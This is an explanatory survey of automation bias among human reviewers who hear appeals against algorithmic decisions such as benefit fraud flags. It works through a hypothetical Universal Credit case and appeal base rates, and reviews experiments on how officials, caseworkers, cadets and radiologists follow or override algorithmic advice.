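# Automation bias among human reviewers who hear appeals against algorithmic decisions

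## Appeals against algorithmic decisions and the ways a reviewer can defer

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or that an official makes by relying on a system's output. The system may be a trained model or a short formula. Welfare agencies use such systems to calculate payments and pick out claims for fraud checks, some judges see a risk score before they set bail, and banks score loan applicants. Governments often promise the people who lose out that a human will look at the case again. An appeal reviewer is the person who does this and has the power to uphold, change or cancel the decision.

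That promise matters only if the reviewer can reach a different answer when the system is wrong. Research that began with airline pilots gives reason to doubt this, because people who work alongside automation sometimes follow it against evidence in front of them. But a reviewer can also uphold a wrong decision because a document that would have exposed the error never reached the file, or because the agency's rules treat the system's method as settled. The person who appealed cannot tell which of these happened, because in every case they receive a letter upholding the decision.

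### One disputed decision at three stages

In a hypothetical case, a woman claims Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, as a single parent. A data-matching program finds a man's bank account registered at her address and labels the claim as probably coming from an undeclared couple. An official reads the label, stops her payments and tells her to repay £4,300. The man is a former partner who moved out a year earlier and never told his bank.

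The appellant's first step is internal review, in which another official of the body that made the decision reconsiders it. That official may look at everything again, including the facts, the law and any document the appellant sends in. A phone call to her landlord might settle the matter. But the official works from the same screens as the first official, reads the same guidance and answers to the same managers.

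If the department stands by its decision, the claimant can ask for tribunal review. A body outside the agency then reconsiders the facts and law and can substitute its own decision. A British benefits tribunal decides the question afresh, based on the circumstances at the date of the original decision. The claimant can appear in person, and the tribunal can believe her without further proof. But the department still prepares the bundle of papers, and the bank record may reach the tribunal as a single line reading "address match" unless somebody asks for more.

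A court re-examines far less. In judicial review, which tests whether a public body acted lawfully, the judges would normally examine how the department made its decision, not whether the man lived at the address. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) sets out grounds on which a UK court might intervene. An official who looked only at the label may have failed to take account of relevant considerations. Following the label without reflection may amount to "fettering" a discretion, which means surrendering in advance a judgement that the official has a duty to make. An official who never properly examined the facts may also have breached the duty of inquiry. When Kazim and Tomlinson wrote, courts had yet to apply any of these principles to over-reliance on automation. A claimant who wins on such a ground usually gets a fresh decision from the same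 department rather than the money she claimed.

So only the official and the tribunal ask whether the man was living there, and a factual error that neither of them corrects will probably stand.

Reviewers should, above all, add new evidence, since the program compared two databases and had no information about the removal van. A human can also apply a loose legal test, such as whether two people live together as a couple, to facts that no database field records. The reviewer's mistakes should also fall on different cases from the system's, because a second check that fails wherever the first one failed only adds delay. In *Believing or doubting*, an article from the research lab of the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) likewise argues that human oversight in general is a formality unless the human can provide a genuine alternative to the system's output.

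### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, while discounting evidence that the machine is wrong. In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined it as treating automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Kazim and Tomlinson note that researchers still widely use this definition.

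The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when most pilots in an early simulator study shut down the wrong engine on the advice of an automated checklist. An omission error is missing a problem because the system failed to flag it. In the benefit case, the reviewer makes a commission error by upholding the finding because of the label, even though the ex-partner's new tenancy agreement is in the file. Suppose the file also contains a letter showing that the woman cares for a disabled parent and qualifies for an extra payment. The program has no rule for identifying carers, so it raises no flag, and the reviewer overlooks the letter. This omission error is much harder to discover afterwards because there is no output to compare with the facts.

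In the philosophy paper *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people never consult readily accessible evidence against the output, from a strong form, in which they consider that evidence and follow the output anyway. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence and the strong form as handing one's judgement over to the machine. Both can occur on appeal, but the weak form ought to be less common there than in a cockpit, because the appellant has written in to say that the output is wrong, usually with reasons, and the reviewer's job is to read them.

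Kate Goddard systematically reviewed research on automation bias for a doctoral thesis in 2012, and published the review as a journal article that year with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt. Goddard kept 74 of 13,821 papers, most of them on aviation or healthcare, and judged the bias to be "a fairly robust and generic effect" across fields. Only four studies were good enough and similar enough to pool. Three tested how clinicians read heart traces with or without a computer's interpretation, and the fourth tested whether nurses could spot errors in medication orders. When the computer was wrong, people who had its advice erred in 231 of 427 cases, compared with 172 of 407 for people without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

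People in the control group, who received no algorithmic advice, were still wrong 42% of the time, so most of the agreement with wrong advice would have happened without it. Counting every case in which a reviewer endorses a wrong output as automation bias therefore badly exaggerates the bias.

Goddard therefore preferred to measure "negative consultations", in which a person gives a correct answer, then sees wrong advice and switches. In four further studies of medical software, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. The software also helped people correct their own errors. In one of the four studies, 12% of cases went from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong. Most of the studies in the review found that decision support improved performance overall. This is awkward for an appeals system, because an agency can truthfully report that its officials decide better with the software while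 a small but steady number of people lose cases that an unaided official would have got right.

Newer systems have not removed the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey by more than 100 experts, finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It adds that the bias's size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. In an experiment the report highlights, 2,784 people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Overturning a decision also takes extra effort in many appeal offices, because the reviewer must write a page of reasons and make a new calculation instead of sending the standard letter used to uphold it.

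Workload also matters, though the findings are mixed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) links complacency, a related failure in which people stop monitoring a system properly, to having several tasks compete for attention. Kazim and Tomlinson report that later work found automation bias in people doing a single task, especially where checking the output was complicated, and that some of it suggests too light a workload can also increase reliance. Goddard found that trust in the system and lack of confidence in one's own judgement also increased reliance. A new reviewer with a technical case and a long queue therefore has most of the risk factors.

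This evidence comes from settings very different from a benefits office. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, examined 35 systematic reviews of AI in government and found that surprisingly little of the literature dealt with automation bias. Kazim and Tomlinson conclude that the bias could arise among officials, but that nobody should presume it merely because an official works with a computer. That seems right, because the older studies establish that skilled people can fall into it but do not give a rate that can be applied to appeals.

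### Anchoring, algorithm aversion and justified reliance

Anchoring is the tendency of a number or verdict seen first to influence later judgement, whether it came from a machine or a person. If a clerk had decided by hand that the woman was living with a partner, a reviewer who read the clerk's conclusion before the evidence would have been influenced in the same way. Barot describes a study in which doctors made worse diagnoses after bad advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or from a person. Barot suggests that the advice may have swayed them because they had not yet formed their own view, rather than because they deferred to an algorithm.

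Warning reviewers about the system's error rate might help if they trust machines too much, but it will do little if the problem is anchoring. In that case, the order in which they read the file should change instead. Blind review, in which the reviewer records a judgement without first seeing the system's output, is meant to address both problems.

The two are nearly impossible to separate in real appeals. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which examines both effects among people using AI in pathology, favours Goddard's negative consultation as the measure of automation bias because it screens out other errors of judgement. But that measure requires an answer given before the advice, and appeal reviewers ordinarily start from the decision under challenge. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts cases by whether the person's first answer was right, whether the AI's advice was right, and whether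 the person then switched. It warns that when the first answer and the advice agree, nobody can infer whether the person relied on the advice. Similarly, a reviewer who upholds a decision may have deferred to it or may have reached the same view independently.

Some people show the opposite bias, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to discount algorithmic advice more than it deserves, often after seeing it err. In experiments that Barot summarises, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes chose worse human forecasts instead. Appeal reviewers seem prone to this bias because the decisions they see are mostly ones that somebody thinks the system got wrong. A reviewer with this bias overturns sound decisions. Appellants will not object to these errors, but they harm public finances or the other party to the case, such as a landlord or employer.

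Reliance on a system can also be justified. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition under which people rely appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. A reviewer who checks the bank record, finds that the appellant opened the account last month, and upholds the decision has agreed with the system without deferring to it.

A harder question is whether a reviewer may rely on a system's good record instead of checking its output. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that this can be rational where the system clearly outperforms people on something they cannot verify, or cannot verify in a reasonable amount of time. Zerilli and colleagues go further and would effectively bar human operators from interfering with the outputs of a machine that performs substantially better than humans, since interference makes the results worse. This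 is a serious argument against having human reviewers at all, and it may well hold for ordinary decisions. But appeals are not ordinary decisions, as the arithmetic below shows. The appellant may also have supplied a fact that the system never had, and the system's record without that fact is a poor guide to what it would have decided with it.

Jovchevski and colleagues also discuss the reviewer who defers to the system out of honest self-doubt, which they do not excuse in every case. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy but is not confident, and so defers to a high-risk score. The officer knows that the system learned from data containing too few gig workers. The system's general accuracy is therefore no reason to trust its score for this applicant, however unsure the officer feels. The same reasoning applies to appeals, where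 unusual cases are likely to be common.

### Three sources of deference

The term psychological deference covers automation bias and anchoring, which both arise in the reviewer's own judgement. In the benefit case, the tenancy agreement is in the file and no rule stops the reviewer from acting on it, but the reviewer upholds the decision because the program's label feels more reliable than a stranger's paperwork.

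Without the tenancy agreement, the file would contain only the label, a confidence score and the woman's bare denial. This could happen if she never knew that the program had matched a bank account, and so did not think to prove where her former partner had gone. Even a fully independent reviewer could read every page and still uphold the decision. Such deference is evidential dependence, which arises because the reviewer sees only what the system or its operator put in the file. It is not automation bias by the standard of Jovchevski and colleagues, which requires contrary evidence that someone with the right expertise could recognise by making the effort. Evidence that exists elsewhere does not count if the person who needs it could get it only with unreasonable effort.

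Negligence and dependence can be hard to distinguish. If one phone call would have produced the tenancy agreement, failing to make it looks more like negligence when the reviewer had the time and authority to call, but not when they had six minutes for the file. Jovchevski and colleagues put errors caused by an unreasonable workload outside automation bias, and the remedy in that situation lies with whoever sets the workload.

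Instructed deference occurs when policy, precedent or a manager requires the reviewer to accept the system's method. Suppose the department's guidance requires reviewers to treat an address match scoring above 80 as proof of a shared household unless the claimant produces a court order. The reviewer believes the tenancy agreement in the file, but upholds the decision despite thinking it wrong, because the agreement is not a court order. A tribunal is free to ignore this guidance, but a higher court's ruling that approved the matching method could bind the tribunal as firmly as the guidance binds the reviewer.

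Pressure can make a reviewer defer, just as an order can. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom preferred to use risk-assessment tools even though they did not think them particularly reliable. They preferred the tools because using them reduced the personal and professional risk of being blamed for a decision.

A remedy for one of these sources can be useless against another. Training on cognitive bias may help the reviewer who undervalued the tenancy agreement, but it cannot put a missing document into a file. Blind review cannot do that either, so a reviewer who cannot see the program's verdict but works from the bundle its operator assembled will still tend to reach the same verdict. That reviewer needs the underlying bank record with its dates, an account of how the match works and how often it fails, and the power to ask for more. Neither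 training nor a fuller file will help a reviewer whose guidance forbids them to act on what they find. Somebody has to withdraw the guidance, or a court has to strike it down. There are already legal grounds for a challenge. Zerilli and colleagues point out that an official who follows departmental policy without considering the individual case also fetters their discretion.

Real cases mix the three kinds of deference. A reviewer who trusts the program will not look for missing records, and a department that trusts it will see no reason to supply them. One way to separate the three when a reviewer has upheld a decision is to ask what would have changed the outcome: reading the evidence before the program's verdict, having one more document, or having permission to disagree.

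### What 390 appeals contain

A reviewer may rely on a system's good record. Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 95% of them right, so 500 are wrong. Suppose also that 40% of the people with wrong decisions appeal, compared with 2% of the people with right ones. These figures are invented, but one would expect such a gap in appeal rates if people have some idea of whether they have been wronged.

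| | Decisions | Share who appeal | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| Right | 9,500 | 2% | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3.9% | 390 |

The reviewer has 390 appeals, and 200 of them (51%) concern wrong decisions. A reviewer who assumes the system is right 95 times in 100, as it is across all 10,000 decisions, will expect only about 20 wrong decisions among the appeals. If they cancel only 20, 180 people with good appeals will lose, even if the reviewer chooses those 20 perfectly.

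An appeal is evidence that the decision is wrong. Before anyone appeals, the odds that a given decision is right are 19 to 1. People with wrong decisions appeal 20 times as often as people with right ones, so the odds for an appealed decision fall to 19 to 20. How far they fall depends entirely on that ratio. If only 10% of people with wrong decisions appealed, 50 of the 240 appeals, or 21%, would involve wrong decisions. If both groups appealed at the same rate, the share would be 5%, and the reviewer's faith in the system would be accurate. An agency that makes appealing slow or frightening may therefore change the mix of its appeals as well as their number, and reviewers cannot see this from the files.

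A reviewer who sees only appealed cases might make the same error in reverse and conclude that the system is no better than a coin toss. Of the 9,610 decisions that nobody appealed, only 300 are wrong, about 3%. Because those 300 never reach a reviewer, even flawless review of every appeal would correct only 200 of the system's 500 errors.

Two rates describe how well a reviewer distinguishes wrong decisions from correct ones. The miss rate is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer upholds, and the false overturn rate is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. A third rate, the overturn rate, is the share of all appeals that succeed. It is the easiest for agencies to publish because they can calculate it without knowing which decisions were wrong.

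Deference defeats review when the reviewer is as likely to uphold a wrong decision as a right one. If *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false overturn rate, the reviewer upholds a wrong decision with probability *m* and a right one with probability 1 − *f*. These probabilities are equal when *m* + *f* = 1, and a person with a good case then has the same chance of winning as a person with a bad one. This happens when the reviewer defers completely (*m* = 100%, *f* = 0) or decides by tossing a coin. The example below shows how four imaginary reviewers would handle the 390 appeals.

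| Reviewer | Miss rate | False overturn rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Weighs the evidence and errs one time in ten either way | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| Does the same in a quarter of files and upholds the rest unread | 77.5% | 2.5% | 13% |

A reviewer who decides appeals by coin toss can have almost the same overturn rate as a careful reviewer, so the rate alone doesn't show how good a reviewer is. A low overturn rate doesn't prove deference either, because even a fully independent reviewer would overturn few decisions if few were wrong.

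The reviewer in the last row is probably the most realistic. People with wrong decisions still win nine times as often as people with right ones (22.5% against 2.5%), and an auditor who looked only at the files in which the reviewer had opened the evidence would find careful work. Yet 155 of the 200 people with wrong decisions lose their appeals.

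## Experiments on people who receive algorithmic advice

Laboratory research on automation bias began with simulated flying. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments, some with an automated aid that was usually but not always right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to flag. They also followed its wrong instructions when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted them, and they did worse on this task than people without the aid.

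Those participants could have caught each mistake by checking a reliable indicator, but few benefits files contain one. Later experiments have used tasks closer to an official's work, and their results vary much more.

### Algorithmic advice compared with human advice

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) found no existing systematic evidence on whether automation bias carried over to administrative decisions. They ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands, with 2,854 participants in all. Participants played members of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. A table showed an HR officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the others read that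 consultants had. All were told that the scores were 95% accurate.

Participants chose a teacher to dismiss, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted them as following the score if they chose the teacher with the lowest one. That teacher never had the worst written evaluation, so participants could not follow both the score and the evaluations. Ordinary citizens took part in the first two studies, which is somewhat realistic because Dutch school boards include lay volunteers. Participants in the third study were civil servants from national and local government.

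| Date | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The source of the score made no detectable difference among the citizens. The two samples together were large enough to detect a gap of about five percentage points, so the analysis could have missed a smaller one.

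The civil servants followed the algorithm's advice significantly less often than the consultants' advice. They took the survey weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to pick out high-risk applicants. A third of them named that case when the survey asked for an example of an algorithm in government. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the rates were closer, at 6.9% for the algorithm and 8.8% for the consultants, and the difference could be due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore attribute the result to the scandal. That seems right, but their study could not show how long such wariness lasts.

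Every participant had two pieces of advice, and in each group between 77% and 89% dismissed the teacher whom the HR officer had criticised. They followed advice given in words, with reasons, over advice given as a number, so these results do not show that people resist advice in general. The civil servants discounted the algorithm's advice more than the consultants' advice, but most of them overrode both.

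No group decided without a score, so the experiment cannot show how having a score changed decisions. If 3% of people would have dismissed the low-scoring teacher after reading only the written evaluations, the score had a large effect, but if 15% would have done so, the score made people less likely to dismiss the teacher. The experiment was designed only to isolate the effect of the advice coming from a machine. The task also had no right answer, and a participant who ignored a score with 95% accuracy may have been wrong to do so.

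The layout also left little chance of observing the weak form of automation bias, in which people never consult the evidence, because the contrary evidence appeared beside the score in the same small table.

A later experiment with a different task also found little difference between human and machine sources. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Cadets changed it 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice. The other participants changed it 12.1% and 11.1% of the time, and neither gap was statistically significant. The cadets responded much more to how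 thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way.

If appeal reviewers behave similarly, much of their deference would remain even if clerks went back to making the initial decisions. It would come more from anchoring on an earlier verdict, or from trusting an apparently competent source, than from any special respect for computers.

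### Advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it in their second and third studies by varying the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname, and others saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among 792 citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed the teacher when she had the Moroccan surname and 8.6% when she had the Dutch one.

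This finding is fragile. It reaches conventional statistical significance only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), and loses it when the analysis excludes people who had not read the task properly. Most of the gap also came from participants who believed the score came from consultants. They dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher in 12.9% of cases and the Dutch one in 6.2%, compared with 11.6% and 10.6% among participants who believed it came from an algorithm. That contrast may be due to chance, but it does not support the worry that people feel freer to act on prejudice when an algorithm seems neutral.

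The civil servants showed the opposite tendency, dismissing the Moroccan-Dutch teacher less often (5.0% against 8.3%), again just after a scandal about discrimination. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite contrary evidence from two 2019 studies by Green and Chen, in which lay people judging American defendants followed a risk score more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

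An overall average could conceal selective adherence on appeal. A reviewer might correct most wrong decisions and still uphold the ones that match a prejudice, so the miss rate would be low overall but high for one group.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tests whether human overseers correct a system that itself discriminates. Most of the team worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In the summer of 2023, they ran the experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of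 their chosen applicants had performed.

One group of professionals decided without algorithmic advice. A second received grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received grades from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The instructions warned the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make participants more sceptical. Those who used the discriminatory system were as likely to follow it as the other group was to follow the fair one. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those who used the fair system still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women, while those who used the discriminatory system favoured men.

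Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the overseers showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the system. The two findings are compatible because advice that changes a small share of choices can still reverse the direction of discrimination if it always pushes the same way. A manager who measured only how often staff agreed with the system would have underestimated its influence.

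The pay scheme probably contributed, because it rewarded participants for choosing strong performers but not for fairness, and the discriminatory models were somewhat more accurate than the fair ones. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. This is closer to following instructions than to automation bias. The interviewees also asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation.

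### Corrections that miss the errors

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people who may adjust recommendations change the right ones, as a useful reviewer must. In autumn 2021, 292 people, about half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how 20 American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. They had a nine-item profile of each student and a recommended figure, which they chose to receive from either a statistical model or another person. They knew that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentile points on average. Sele and Chugunova had selected the human estimates so that the two sources almost never differed by more than two points. Of the participants, 108 had to submit the recommendation unchanged and 184 could adjust it.

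People picked the algorithm in 66% of choices when they could not adjust its figure, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. Those who could adjust the figure did so in 63% of predictions, although it was already filled in and accepting it took no effort. They intervened equally often whether the figure came from the model or a person. When they did intervene, they changed the model's figure by about 0.9 points less than the person's, on a typical change of around ten points. Sele and Chugunova describe this difference as in line with automation bias, but it is very small.

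The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 points instead of 17.4. People also adjusted the worst recommendations less often and by smaller amounts. They changed 60% of the recommendations that were wrong by at least 26 points and 64% of the others.

The participants had the same nine facts as the model and no others, so it would be a mistake to attribute this to deference. Very bad recommendations often involved students whose results did not fit their profiles, which would mislead a human reader in the same direction. An appeal reviewer who only rereads the system's own data is in the same position, and may do harm by adjusting its decisions.

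Effort also affects which errors go uncorrected. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the experiment mentioned earlier. The 2,784 participants, all online workers in the United States, checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had prepared all the figures. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one.

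The extra work led people to accept more wrong figures, but it also stopped them from rejecting correct ones. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared after Beck and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics of the participants. In appeals, a similar trade-off would mean that reviewers uphold more wrong decisions and overturn fewer correct ones, which would harm appellants with good cases.

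Participants caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when they had to apply the definitions printed on the screen to see the mistake. A dispute over whether two people live together as a couple is much more like this last kind of error, since the official can misapply the test even when every entry in the file is accurate.

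A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, and neither did whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. But people who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct figures. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people searching for information with a chatbot. Those who trusted chatbots more gave better answers when the chatbot was right and worse answers when it was wrong. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, however, so their miss rates reflect both deference and the difficulty of the task.

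### Caseworkers, cadets and benefits officials

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, used a task closer to the work of a benefits office, and they did include an unaided group. In mid-2025 they gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles a 45-question test on California's food stamp rules. These caseworkers, who had about four years' experience on average, help people to apply and do not decide claims. Thirty-one answered unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggested answer beside each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance, and the share that were correct varied by caseworker from 53% to 100%.

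The questions were deliberately hard, and unaided caseworkers answered 49% of them correctly. Even with the worst chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, caseworkers scored 57%. They scored 76% with the best, which were right at least 96% of the time. But on the easy questions, where unaided caseworkers did best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds.

The caseworkers also often ignored good advice. Even when the chatbot was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 22% for unaided caseworkers. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and say that mistrust and an inability to judge the chatbot's suggestions may explain it. A general warning to trust the chatbot less would have prevented some errors on easy questions but caused more on hard ones.

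Kahn and colleagues' cadets were better than the public at rejecting bad advice. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's recommendation by looking carefully at the aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8% of the time and the public 18%.

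They suggest that the cadets' training in AI and in high-stakes decisions caused the gap between the cadets and the public, but accept that they cannot prove it. The training was not randomly assigned, and the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft in practice rounds, although the gap remained after a statistical adjustment for this skill.

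Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they label algorithm aversion. That label is doubtful because they counted everyone who did not switch, and they acknowledge that some of these people may have been confident in their first answer. Judging by the number of trials, the count also appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI.

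*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with unemployment insurance adjudicators in Colorado. The adjudicators wrote follow-up questions for claimants and employers in real past cases, some of them with a language model that drafted questions for them to edit. They rated the model highly, and its questions were substantially better than those in the historical files. But adjudicators who worked without the model in the same trial did just as well and were just as fast. A comparison with the historical files alone would have made the model look like a success.

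This trial bears on evidential dependence, although it did not measure deference to a verdict. The answers to an adjudicator's questions become part of the file. If the adjudicator relies on the model to choose those questions, an appeal reviewer who works from that file may never learn what the model left out.

### Why some studies find over-reliance and others find aversion

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. Suppose that officials working alone get 30 claims in 100 wrong, and that they get 45 wrong when they receive wrong advice on every claim, whether from a colleague or from a program. The program has then caused 15 extra errors compared with working alone, but none compared with a colleague's advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared algorithmic advice with human advice and found no automation bias, while Gosciak and colleagues compared advised caseworkers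 with unaided ones and found large harm from wrong suggestions. Gaudeul and colleagues measure aversion against a decider who always takes the system's advice, so almost anyone would count as averse.

An appellant loses the same money whether the reviewer deferred to a program or a clerk, so the comparison with unaided people matters most to them. The comparison with human advice matters for choosing a remedy, because it shows whether the problem is specific to machines or arises with any prior verdict.

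Studies also differ in how much control they leave to the participant. In *We and It*, Chugunova and Sele (2020) reviewed 118 experiments and concluded that people use and sometimes over-use algorithmic support as long as they keep the final say, but dislike handing the decision over. People were also more willing to involve machines in tasks they saw as analytical than in social or moral ones. An appeal reviewer keeps the final say, so these findings suggest more over-reliance than aversion, at least when the dispute is over a calculation of income. The review predates the experiments with language models, but a later result by Sele and Chugunova, in which the option to adjust made the algorithm more popular, fits it well.

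Feedback about an algorithm's accuracy can increase or reduce people's reliance on it. Seeing an algorithm err can turn people against it, but Sele and Chugunova point out that in the best-known experiments on this, by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), people without such feedback were indifferent or preferred the algorithm. Long experience of a reliable system seems to increase reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

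Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use a similar idea to explain why their results differ from those in aviation. Pilots and clinicians had spent years using machines that usually worked, whereas the Dutch participants saw an unfamiliar score once. The researchers expected officials to defer more as they gained experience with accurate systems. If so, a one-off survey will underestimate deference in an agency where the system has run well for a decade. Beck and colleagues' finding that three early errors changed nothing does not contradict this expectation, because their participants had to notice the errors themselves.

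Expertise helps people see that a suggestion is wrong, but not reliably. The caseworkers who got easy questions wrong after an incorrect suggestion belonged to a group that could often answer them unaided. How easily people can see the error probably matters at least as much as expertise. Skitka's participants had reliable indicators to consult in the flight simulator, so their failure to correct the machine is good evidence of automation bias. Beck's participants had the correct figure in front of them, though many missed errors that depended on a definition. Sele and Chugunova's participants had no way to check the maths predictions, so their failure to correct them is very weak evidence of automation bias.

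The stakes in nearly all of this work are low. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus of 75 pence, and the teachers in the Dutch studies were fictional. It is unclear whether real stakes would make people rely on the system more or less. An official might read more carefully when a family's income depends on the answer, or might follow the system because a manager will ask why they departed from it. Researchers can also run experiments on live cases. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a trial in which a child protection service randomly assigned households so that staff saw an algorithm's risk scores for some families and not for others.

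### Advice without an appellant

Participants in these experiments received advice while making their own decisions. Kahn and colleagues did record a first answer, and Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, varied whether people judging simulated defendants saw the AI's assessment before or after making their own. But an appeal reviewer starts from a decision the agency has already made and acted on. Reversing it means telling a colleague, and perhaps a manager, that the agency was wrong.

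In an appeal, the reviewer also hears from someone who says the algorithmic decision is wrong. No participant in any of these studies read a letter from the dismissed teacher or the rejected job applicant explaining what the score had missed. The nearest thing to such a letter is the HR officer's written evaluation in the Dutch studies, which most participants preferred to the score. Unlike the HR officer, an appellant has something to gain from the outcome, and these experiments cannot show how heavily a reviewer would discount the appellant's evidence for that reason.

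## Experiments on people who check a decision already made

None of the experiments below tested working appeal officers reviewing algorithmic decisions. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Xia, Tomaino and colleagues, 2023) comes closest in subject, but it studied the people who might appeal. Participants imagined applying for a bank loan, and they tended to prefer having a human check the algorithm's decision before it reached them over having a human available on appeal.

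Evidence about reviewers has to come from other professionals who check a conclusion that a machine or colleague has already reached. These professionals' behaviour ranges from approving everything to overruling the machine three-quarters of the time.

### Radiologists who see a machine's verdict

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

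| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. But every image carried a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the harm done by wrong suggestions with the help given by right ones. The radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 images with wrong suggestions unaided.

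A later study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), did include unaided readings. Nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers, the difference from Dratsch's result for the most experienced group may not mean much, but both studies suggest that experience helps.

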